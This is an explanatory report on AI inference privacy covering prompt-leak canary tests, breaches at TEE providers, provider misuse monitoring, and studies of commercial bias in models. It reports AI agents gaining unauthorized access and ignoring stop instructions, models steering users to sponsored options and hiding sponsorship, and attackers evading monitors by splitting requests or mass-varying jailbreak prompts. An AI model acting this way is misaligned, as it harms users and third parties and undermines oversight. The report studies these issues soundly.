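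In another case, someone posted a secret address in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it. Three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened the address within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, and concluded that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But that person could have found the address in a log containing only addresses, so the post proves that the address was stored but doesn't prove that anyone read the rest of the prompt.

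Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, was more cautious than MiniMax. It told customers who had used three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

### OpenRouter's response

On November 22, three days after Dragos published its findings, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the gateway had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model). Dragos had flagged some of these providers, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. OpenRouter notified all customers who might be affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

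OpenRouter is adapting the canary method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking network routes for providers that pass requests on to third parties, and will ask for "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring ZDR status to an endpoint.

By December 1 it had not named the three companies. They were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, according to a post on X cited in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). These aren't necessarily the three where Dragos found intruders, because OpenRouter also acted on evidence that providers weren't following their own data policies. Miller notes that sellers of private inference, such as Phala, are overrepresented in this small sample, because together they carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day.

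Rašić argues that there was no security breach, only providers breaking their promises, and calls the ZDR setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". This is a fair description of the marketplace sellers and MiniMax's logs, but it is wrong about the three providers with intruders, which did not know that anyone was stealing from them.

### What planted secrets cannot catch

The method detects people who use what they read. Suppose a reader sees *n* baited prompts and has a probability *u* of using the bait in any one of them. If these chances are independent, the probability that the reader gives themselves away at least once is

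1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ

A thief who tries only 1% of the keys but reads 200 prompts has an 87% chance of being noticed. If the thief tries none of the keys (*u* = 0), the chance is zero however many prompts the researchers send. An employee who browses chats out of curiosity would not leave this kind of trace, nor would a company that trains a model on stored prompts.

Bait also attracts only thieves who want what it offers. Someone who wants cloud accounts will try a planted AWS key, but someone who collects medical letters to blackmail patients would probably ignore it. Dragos could therefore find leaks at a provider but couldn't show that the other providers hadn't leaked data.

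The results don't give an industry-wide leak rate either, because the team chose which services to test and how often. A used key also doesn't always show where the leak happened. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* points out that every company along the route can see the whole prompt and answer.

The method's main advantage is that developers can use it without the provider's permission. Dragos recommends that developers plant canary credentials in their own prompts and treat any use of them as an incident. The developer of the patient's app could plant them in test requests and learn something about a provider that had never agreed to an audit.

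### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the protected environment

Most of the providers Dragos tested handle requests in readable form on ordinary servers, whereas NEAR AI runs models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). NEAR AI disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (November 9, 2026) that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models on its servers. The intruder could run code on one server and, on November 8, could have observed requests, including those in confidential mode, while the server was processing them.

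The hardware had not failed. NEAR AI explains that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". SGLang has to read a prompt to run the model on it, so anyone who controls SGLang can read it too. Attestation would presumably not have detected the problem, because the server had loaded the intended program.

The intruder then accessed systems that the TEE had never covered. They downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, with plan and balance details for some, from an internal system behind a discontinued chat product. They also reached 18 agents on an older deployment and took data including chat history, settings and logs. NEAR AI found no indication that the intruder had opened stored conversations or files from the chat product.

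With the patient's agent in confidential mode, the intruder could have seen her letter only if a request containing it had passed through that one server during the attack. If her agent had been one of the 18 older ones, the intruder could have taken every task record the agent had stored.

NEAR AI's report attributes the attack to the flaw in SGLang. Miller adds two problems that were NEAR AI's responsibility and that its report doesn't mention. The company had never set the password that is supposed to protect SGLang's administrative functions, and a bug in its own proxy, a program that relays outside requests to the model server, let the intruder reach those functions. Miller also gives a longer period for the attack, from November 6 to 8.

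NEAR AI contacted the people whose account details or agents the intruder had reached, and said that other users didn't need to do anything. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), it had not said whether it had contacted anyone whose requests had passed through the affected server, or whether the server had handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which runs one of its models in NEAR AI's TEEs. A service designed to keep few records of its users' requests may struggle to work out whom to warn.

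### Phala: a server in developer mode

Phala sells only private inference in TEEs, so its hardware also serves as evidence that it keeps its ZDR promise. According to Miller, who cites Phala's incident report, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. Such modes let engineers test software without the full security checks. The attack also required breaking into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE.

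Miller connects this breach to the thefts Dragos found and thinks a properly used TEE should have prevented it. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar problems, in which Phala's customer traffic passed through software left in development mode.

A device that checks attestations before sending data should refuse a server in such a mode, if the attestation shows the mode. But most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, came through OpenRouter until that traffic stopped on November 11. In an ordinary request through a gateway, the user's device has no direct encrypted connection to the TEE, so the gateway can read the text and the user has to rely on it to check the server.

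### Venice: a key outside the envelope

Venice, a reseller of private inference, offers end-to-end encryption to keep its own gateway from reading user data. The user's device encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it, and Venice's servers forward the encrypted prompt. The device also sends its own public key, which the TEE uses to encrypt the answer.

Venice uses a message format, designed by NEAR AI and kept by Phala as an older option, in which this reply key travels outside the encrypted part. On every request, Venice's server rewrites the part of the message that holds the key, so an insider at Venice or someone who broke into its servers could substitute a different key and read the answers.

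A security researcher who writes as KTibow reported this weakness in November. KTibow also argued that Venice or Phala could make the model repeat the earlier conversation in its answer, which would expose the prompts too. In the patient's case, the repeated conversation would include her doctor's letter, whereas a single answer might reveal only the search for an endocrinologist.

Nobody is known to have stolen data through this weakness. But Venice had promised that it could not read its users' conversations, and with this format users partly had to trust it not to. The device could prevent key swapping by encrypting the reply key together with the prompt, so that nobody could change one without the other.

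### The volunteers who looked first

Google and Meta paid professional auditors to examine their systems. For the smaller sellers, volunteers do most of this work. They read the open-source code and the attestation evidence and look for anything the operator could change without the change appearing in the attestation. Miller lists only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review by the firm zkSecurity of dstack, a component that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encryption all depend on. He knows of no bug bounty that covers any private inference provider of this kind.

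Since March, four volunteer reviews had examined the code in which KTibow found Venice's weakness, and all four missed it. Miller did one of them, and Juraj Bednar, a Slovak developer and founder of a hackerspace, did two. Miller's account is more credible because he admits that his own review missed the weakness. But he also has an interest in how readers explain the failure. He blames an unsystematic approach to auditing, which is kinder to the reviewers than the possibility that they weren't careful enough.

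The volunteers came closer to finding the attack at NEAR AI. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for the service, has published reviews of every NEAR AI software image since July, several dozen so far. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy shielded them from outside requests. teemoon says its audits "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack, which used a bug in the proxy and a control function that could run code.

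The password was still missing in November, though the warning had been public since the summer. Publishing the code and configuration let an outsider find a serious problem before the attack, but it didn't ensure that anyone at NEAR AI would act on it.

### Where the protection failed

Judging from the published accounts, attestation could have helped in few of these cases.

| Where the failure was | Case | Could an attestation check on the user's device have helped? |
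|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None of these | Not applicable |
| Software inside the TEE | The flaw in SGLang at NEAR AI | No, because the server had loaded the intended program |
| Configuration | The missing password at NEAR AI | Only if someone had first taken that configuration off the approved list |
| Configuration | The developer mode at Phala | Probably, if the attestation showed the mode and the device made the check itself |
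| Parts outside the TEE | NEAR AI's older agents and account data, Phala's dashboard, Venice's server | No, because attestation doesn't cover them |

The intruders at NEAR AI and Phala needed neither a $159 circuit board nor physical access to a data center. A second root of trust, like the one Apple requires in Google's data centers, would not have fixed the missing password or the exposed agents. For sellers of this size, ordinary precautions such as setting passwords, keeping developer modes off customers' servers and moving stored histories into the TEE would probably prevent more theft than better chips.

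The empty hardware row is weak evidence that nobody attacks chips in use. According to the KU Leuven team, the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. If a data center's owner read memory that way but never used the passwords found there, none of Dragos's planted secrets would have been triggered.

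## Company records: misuse monitoring without access to customer data

Private inference would hide a patient's letter from the provider, but also the requests of someone using the model to break into a bank. This conflict became a commercial dispute in 2026, when Anthropic required business customers to let it store their prompts if they wanted to use its most capable models, and many objected. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced systems in which software looks for misuse in text that their staff can't read.

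Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements and help pages, which show what the companies have committed to but not how well their software works.

### Attacks spread over many requests

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can still check each request automatically as it runs. An attacker can get around this by dividing the work between conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security engineer might ask either question for good reasons.

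A provider can combine weak clues from separate requests, as someone watching an agent's network traffic can. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and one user keeps sending requests of a kind that attackers send twice as often as honest engineers do. One such request raises the provider's estimate that this user is an attacker from 0.01% to 0.02%. Fifteen independent requests multiply the odds by 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and raise the estimate to about 77%. A provider could use the same calculation to infer the patient's thyroid disorder, so software that can find attacks this way could also be programmed to find illnesses.

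If a provider keeps only a suspicion score for each request and deletes the text, the scores can't capture links between requests, such as the same stolen password appearing in two accounts. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some information from earlier activity.

Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Some attackers also use accounts stolen from business customers, who would want to know that their accounts were being misused.

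An agent can cause harm without any attacker, for example by continuing to act after its user tells it to stop. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Each step an agent takes may look harmless, and someone may notice the problem only by comparing the whole sequence with what the user asked for.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

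On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days for its "Mythos-class" models, which include Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%.

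The rule affected organizations that had zero data retention (ZDR), including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The stored data stayed with the cloud company for customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's service. Nothing changed for consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

Anthropic says its staff can't read stored conversations by default. If automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them.

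These are serious precautions against a curious employee, but they would help less against a court, which could order Anthropic to keep the data longer, as Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to do in 2025. If the developer of the patient's app had switched from an older model under ZDR to Fable 5, Anthropic would have stored all five of the patient's requests instead of none.

Kerner, citing press reports, writes that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the change. Booz Allen barred the models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. Regulated companies also had practical objections: letting another party hold sensitive data may require a company to notify all its customers and change its contracts, and some laws limit who may see legal or drug-safety files.

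Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular, but it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in an August risk report quoted by Axios.

### Two systems that leave the text with the customer

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) alongside Claude Fable 5.1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 of them helped design EFS, so the work had presumably begun before OpenAI's preview.

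| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's own cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted at OpenAI (an option in development in August) |
| Who controls the encryption keys | The customer, if it is eligible and chooses to | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer |
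| What the automated checks read | Stored prompts and answers from many requests | A "rolling window" of recent traffic | Related interactions |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Which people may read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

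If the developer of the patient's app used EFS with all its options, the system would work roughly like this:

1. The app sends a request, and Claude processes it and returns an answer or a tool call.
2. The prompt and the answer go into the developer's cloud storage, encrypted with the developer's key. Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copy of their own.
3. Anthropic's software reads the recent requests together. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
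4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
5. The developer's security staff receive the alert and look up the original requests in their own storage.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the misuse checks. Pogorelec reports that all the data stays in the cloud company's environment.

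Customers switch on each part of EFS separately: their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. The patient therefore couldn't tell from the name EFS alone who holds the key to her letter.

### Who learns of an attack

The clearest difference between the two announcements is that OpenAI receives a limited signal about each risk, while Anthropic sends its flags to the customer. How much this matters depends on who is responsible for the misuse.

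If a thief has stolen a bank employee's login, the bank's own security team is the best group to notify, because it can call the employee and ask whether she made the requests. The bank is also the best party to notify if an agent has exceeded its instructions, because it knows what the instructions were. Both systems notify the bank in these cases.

The bank is a poor recipient for the alert if the attacker works in its security team, and a criminal company would ignore it. OpenAI could respond to its signal by suspending the account. Anthropic writes that flags "go directly to the customer", without saying whether it also gets a copy. Even under ZDR, however, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If those results include the patterns that EFS finds, the two systems differ much less than they appear to from the announcements. Anthropic depends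 heavily on its customers' honesty if the results cover only single requests.

Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing its customers. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks organizations to apply so that the company can confirm their eligibility, and doesn't promise access. This check works for a large bank but less well for an app developer whose own customers are strangers, since an honest developer may still lack the staff to investigate them.

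OpenAI's approach has the opposite weakness, because the company may have to act on an alert it can't check. A cyberattack alert would have the same category and high severity whether it concerned a criminal or a company testing its own defenses. A customer who appeals can choose to share the underlying text with OpenAI, but that choice isn't entirely voluntary if the customer's service is down until the appeal succeeds.

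The signal itself reveals little. With 16 categories and four severity levels, for example, there would be 64 possible alerts, so each could carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the real categories.

### How software can read what staff cannot

A program normally has to decrypt text before searching it for patterns, so the customer must let the provider's software use the customer's key. A safeguard must then keep the provider's engineers from using that access to read the text.

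OpenAI's August announcement doesn't explain what that is, but the company said it would publish a technical white paper in September. The likely components are encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation, which Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, names in the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

Misuse detection and customer-held keys could be combined in the same way as the key release that protects a model's weights. The misuse detector would run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the customer's key system would check the attestation and release the key only to the approved detector. The detector would decrypt the recent requests in isolated memory, compare them, and output a category and a severity. This would match OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, which describes the company's systems as discarding the data after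 analysis and keeping only narrow signals about abuse.

If OpenAI has built it this way, an engineer could read the letter only by defeating the hardware or changing the approved program. If the detector instead runs on ordinary servers, the protection depends on OpenAI's internal access rules, much as it did on Anthropic's under its 30-day rule. Anthropic's announcement leaves the same question open for EFS. Neither announcement gives the length of the period the checks cover, their error rates, or a way for customers to inspect the detector.

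The detector is harder to open to inspection than the rest of such a system. If OpenAI published its detector, as Apple publishes its server software, attackers could test their requests against it until some passed. But if the detector stays secret, customers can't rule out that it also looks for business plans or illnesses. Even a 6-bit signal is enough to identify one of 64 medical specialties. Outside auditors could examine the program under a confidentiality agreement, as Meta allowed for its models and prompts. Gogia also considers verification the hard part and the architecture itself entirely feasible.

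Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs. Updates may be the most persistent challenge, because the provider has to change the detector whenever attackers change their methods. Each new version is another program that reads everyone's text. Customers have to trust the provider if they accept updates automatically, but insisting on reviewing every version would slow the response to new attacks.

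### Isolating the data while the model runs

Private Safety Processing and EFS control who can see stored text, but they don't by themselves hide it while the model is running. An intruder like the one Dragos caught copying requests as they arrived could take the patient's letter before these storage rules applied.

OpenAI intends its Private Inference to close this gap. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced a test with a small group of customers on November 25. The model runs on attested hardware, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. OpenAI says it is adding more of this hardware for a wider release.

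Private Inference and ZDR with Private Safety Processing are the two parts of a business package called Private Intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). A customer would need both parts to keep OpenAI's staff from seeing the letter during and after the request while still letting software look for misuse.

In September, Cohere began offering similar isolation at no extra charge for Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. The isolation uses Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP for the processors and protected mode for the NVIDIA GPUs. Because customers don't share a deployment, one customer should have less opportunity to learn about another from a shared cache. Intel's attestation service confirms that each machine matches a configuration approved by Cohere, Intel and NVIDIA.

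Cohere's Manoj Govindassamy told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the check runs for every request or only when the machine starts. The timing matters because a report that arrives with the answer is too late to protect that request.

Govindassamy also said that no one, including Cohere, can see customer data. A company in that position can't investigate misuse by reading requests, so it would have to run a detector inside the protected environment or rely on its customers to look for misuse.

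The four systems had reached different stages by early December:

| System | Purpose | Status | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing | Monitoring | Tests with early customers in August; OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September | Eligible business and API customers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Monitoring | Public beta since November | Eligible organizations using Claude directly or through Amazon or Google; Microsoft to follow |
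| Private Inference | Isolation while the model runs | Early test since November 25, with no date for general release | Small group of business customers |
| Model Vault's encrypted tier | Isolation while the model runs | Available since September 16 | Model Vault customers |

### The customer is not always the user

The OpenAI and Anthropic systems don't cover consumer plans. If the patient uses ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro, the provider's ordinary storage rules apply to her letter.

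If she uses an app built on one of these systems, the "customer" who controls her data is the app's developer. Under ordinary ZDR, with tools that run on her device, her five requests could leave no stored copy on anyone's server. With EFS, the developer has to store them so the software can compare them. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers must still keep data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, although they set their own retention rules. Her letter would be in the developer's cloud account instead of Anthropic's long-term storage, and the developer may be a much smaller company with weaker security. A court could order the developer to hand the letter over.

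Similarly, if her employer provides the agent, the employer's security staff receive the alerts and can open the requests that triggered them. She might mind a coworker reading about her thyroid more than a stranger at Anthropic doing so.

OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting, even under ZDR, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. If the software wrongly flags a photo of a child's rash that a parent sends to a doctor, a human reviewer could see it. OpenAI says other frontier providers have the same legal duty. Anthropic's announcement of EFS doesn't mention an exception for such images, but the company presumably needs one.

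The exception would be awkward to combine with Private Inference. If OpenAI applies it there, the isolated hardware would need a way to release a flagged image to staff, and customers would have to trust the software not to release anything else.

### Is provider monitoring worth the cost?

The case for monitoring is strongest for agents that can attack other people's computers, because the victims never agreed to the customer's privacy terms and can't protect themselves by choosing another provider. Many customers also want monitoring to protect themselves, since a stolen account or an agent that ignores instructions can harm them first.

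However, the companies have published little evidence that these systems catch attackers. The operation against 50 organizations shows that attackers work across sessions, but it doesn't show that EFS would have stopped them. A careful attacker could also run an open model on a private machine, where no provider monitors it. That model would probably be weaker, so monitoring might still keep the attacker from using the most dangerous tools.

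False alarms add to the customer's staffing costs. If a bank's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, the bank's staff must review 50 harmless cases a day. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to review flagged cases themselves. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and data transfers.

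Anthropic's change of course weakens its earlier argument that it had to keep the data itself. The company called retention essential in August, then offered an alternative within weeks. Until EFS was ready, it also gave eligible customers plain ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, so it was evidently willing to go without their stored data for a while, perhaps because it had checked who they were.

Central storage lets a provider detect attacks spread across several customers, which customer-held storage may not. Suppose a thief uses stolen accounts at ten companies and sends a small part of an attack through each. A provider that holds all the requests can put the parts together. If each company keeps its requests in its own cloud account under its own key, its security team sees only its own part. Automated software could still connect the parts if every customer allowed it to compare their data with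 other customers' data, but a bank might insist on keeping its logs to itself.

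## When the user and the provider want different things

Even if the patient's letter never reaches her model provider in readable form, she could still get worse care. When she asks for an endocrinologist, her agent could pick a clinic that pays the provider for referrals over a better one nearby.

Hiding a user's data from the provider protects confidentiality, which helps keep the provider from using the data against her. It does little for loyalty, which is whether the agent acts for her when her interests and the provider's differ. The model still has to work with the data, and a model that favors a sponsor can use it to steer her without any person seeing it.

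Attestation can show which model a server loaded, but not what the developer trained that model to favor. The provider also decides which requests the model refuses, which shops and search engines it uses by default, what it costs and who may use it.

### A mathematician's drafts

A customer who competes with the provider depends heavily on confidentiality. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, asked OpenAI whether it had used his unpublished work. He and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been studying whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and predict infinite speeds. On August 15 they obtained a blow-up result for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, throughout the research. Scientific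 American reports that he thought these prompts were private.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had solved the more famous problem for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company began work on September 1, after hearing rumors that others had solved two major problems. Both teams applied a smooth outside force to the fluid, an approach that Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing.

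Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions or given the model access to them. OpenAI's staff told him the model didn't look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. He also wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

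OpenAI denies using the pair's work. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before publication and that the proofs differ significantly. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

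No public evidence shows that OpenAI used the drafts. The later denial covers the weeks around the August result, but not drafts from earlier in the project. Outsiders can't check the denial, because only OpenAI has the records of what it trained on. Live Science adds that the rules for using Buckmaster's drafts may depend on whether he had an enterprise agreement or an ordinary consumer account, and that it was unclear which he had.

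De-identification offers little protection in a case like this, because removing Buckmaster's name from a draft leaves the mathematical idea, which is what a competitor would want. Private inference that kept no data would have helped much more, because OpenAI would have had no readable copy to train on and could have answered his question by pointing to the design.

But it would not have prevented the race, because OpenAI's account is that a rumor was enough to start its project. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now have reason to stop sharing promising ideas with one another.

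Some large companies already keep sensitive work away from outside models. Nvidia was among the companies that restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the 30-day retention rule, and it moved such work to its own models, according to press reports cited by Kerner. These reports show that customers are worried, not that Anthropic misused anything. Nvidia could switch easily because it develops its own models, an option few of Anthropic's customers have.

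### Sponsored flights and books

A shopper's agent has a conflict of interest if its provider earns more from one option than from another. This conflict is now real, since OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt (standing instructions that a company adds before the user's message) encouraged each model to favor certain airlines but didn't require it to. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost little more than half as much.

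Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. But when Claude 4.5 Opus brought up a sponsored alternative to a flight the user had already chosen, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

The models also used personal details. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid occupation and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. Private inference wouldn't prevent this, because the model would still read those details inside the protected hardware. Removing the details beforehand would prevent it, but could leave poorer users worse off, since some models recommend the expensive flight less often when a user seems poor.

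*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. In this version, that flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700, so a traveler who followed the advice would have paid about $750 more. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%.

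The table helps people who read it before they choose. An agent that books a flight on its own may never show the user a table, although she could ask for one in her instructions. Maier and colleagues also found a problem that they don't expect comparison tables to solve. When a system prompt promoted payday lenders, the open models mentioned payday loans to users in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

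*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect on people by having 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the catalog to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models.

| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
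|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Labels didn't change people's choices by a statistically significant amount, which is a problem for regulation that relies on disclosure. But participants who had chatted with a persuasive model kept their book instead of taking a dollar about as often as the others, so the persuasion didn't leave them with books they valued less.

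In all three studies, the researchers wrote the promotional instructions themselves, so the results show how models and shoppers respond to such instructions, not whether any provider uses them. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own".

### The maker's own services

A provider doesn't need advertisers to have a conflict of interest if it also sells services that its agent can choose. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models 20 kinds of programming task for which several companies offer comparable services. Ten models had ties to one of those companies, and three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had none. For each of the ten, the researchers calculated

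bias = (how often the model chose the affiliated company's services) − (how often the three independent models chose them)

The subtraction adjusts for a service's popularity, which may influence any model's choice. In one task, for example, every model chose Google's messaging service except Amazon's models, which chose Amazon's.

Six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias, of up to 18.8 percentage points. The bias reached 39.2 points when the models worked as agents and wrote ten files per project. Agents also tended to stick with their early choices. In the strongest case, an agent that had chosen the affiliated company in the first file stayed with it 90.3% of the time in later files where it could easily have switched.

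An earlier study, *The Invisible Hand* (2025), found that models sometimes replaced services in code that users had already written. This may be unintentional, because a company's models may have seen more of that company's documentation in training, but it still makes the customer more dependent on one supplier.

Users rarely see these choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes an AI travel agent that searches Expedia instead of Booking.com in the background, which limits the hotels it can offer. It also cites an experiment in which AI shopping agents penalized products labeled "Sponsored" but favored those the platform endorsed. A shop could therefore steer other companies' agents by replacing the label with an endorsement.

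### When the provider is the opponent

Suppose the agent cancels the patient's trip to Chicago and fails to rebook it, and the provider refuses to pay for her loss. If she asks the same agent to draft a complaint against the provider, the provider receives the draft, including any weaknesses in her case that she admits.

A court might not treat the chat as confidential either. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) describes *United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 case in which a criminal defendant used the consumer version of Claude on his own initiative to prepare his defense. The judge held that the rules protecting a client's dealings with a lawyer didn't cover the material. In another case that year, a court protected AI-assisted documents prepared by someone without a lawyer, so the outcome depends on the circumstances.

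Private inference would keep the draft from the provider. But a system that deletes everything can hurt the user, because the record of what the agent did may be her best evidence. She would need a copy on her own device.

Even if the provider can't see the draft, the agent's advice may favor its maker. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 prompt templates to ask 21 of those companies' models to discuss them. They found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers than on other companies, and no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Google and Meta. On a scale where 1 would mean total bias towards the maker, xAI's models scored 0.15.

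In one of the stories, a customer had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. Asked what to do, Claude Opus 4.7 advised, "Keep your subscription." Finke and Casper chose this example because the answer was unusually favorable to Anthropic. Most answers were less one-sided, which makes the bias hard for an individual user to notice. Finke and Casper don't know whether the companies intended the bias.

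Results from other tests vary. *Value Leakage* (2026) checked whether a model's forecast about the future of AI changed when a social media post tagged the model's maker. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not favor OpenAI, and a Gemini model disfavored Google.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) traced part of models' self-preference to the system prompt. The researchers asked models to match good and bad words with the names of AI products. GPT-4o had no clear preference when the prompt didn't identify it. When the prompt correctly called it ChatGPT, it favored ChatGPT over Gemini in about 94% of answers, and when the prompt called it Gemini, it favored Gemini almost every time. Developers could try leaving the maker's name out of the prompt, though this might not help with models that learned their identity in training.

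### Requests the provider forbids

Some conflicts between a user and a provider also affect other people. If the patient asks her agent to guess a colleague's password so it can move a shared meeting, a refusal protects the colleague. Providers argue that they need such limits, and some monitoring for misuse, because their models can seriously harm people other than the user.

Even a loyal human assistant would have to refuse that request. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes that developers train agents to be loyal to their users except when an action would break the law. But providers' rules often go further than the law, and the paper warns that a developer's own definition of harmlessness can interfere with loyalty.

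Suppose the patient is abroad, has run out of levothyroxine and asks which local pharmacies sell it without a prescription. A refusal would mainly protect her from her own mistakes, or the provider from a lawsuit. A rule against using the agent to build a competing product would protect only the provider. The user usually can't tell which of these interests a refusal is meant to protect.

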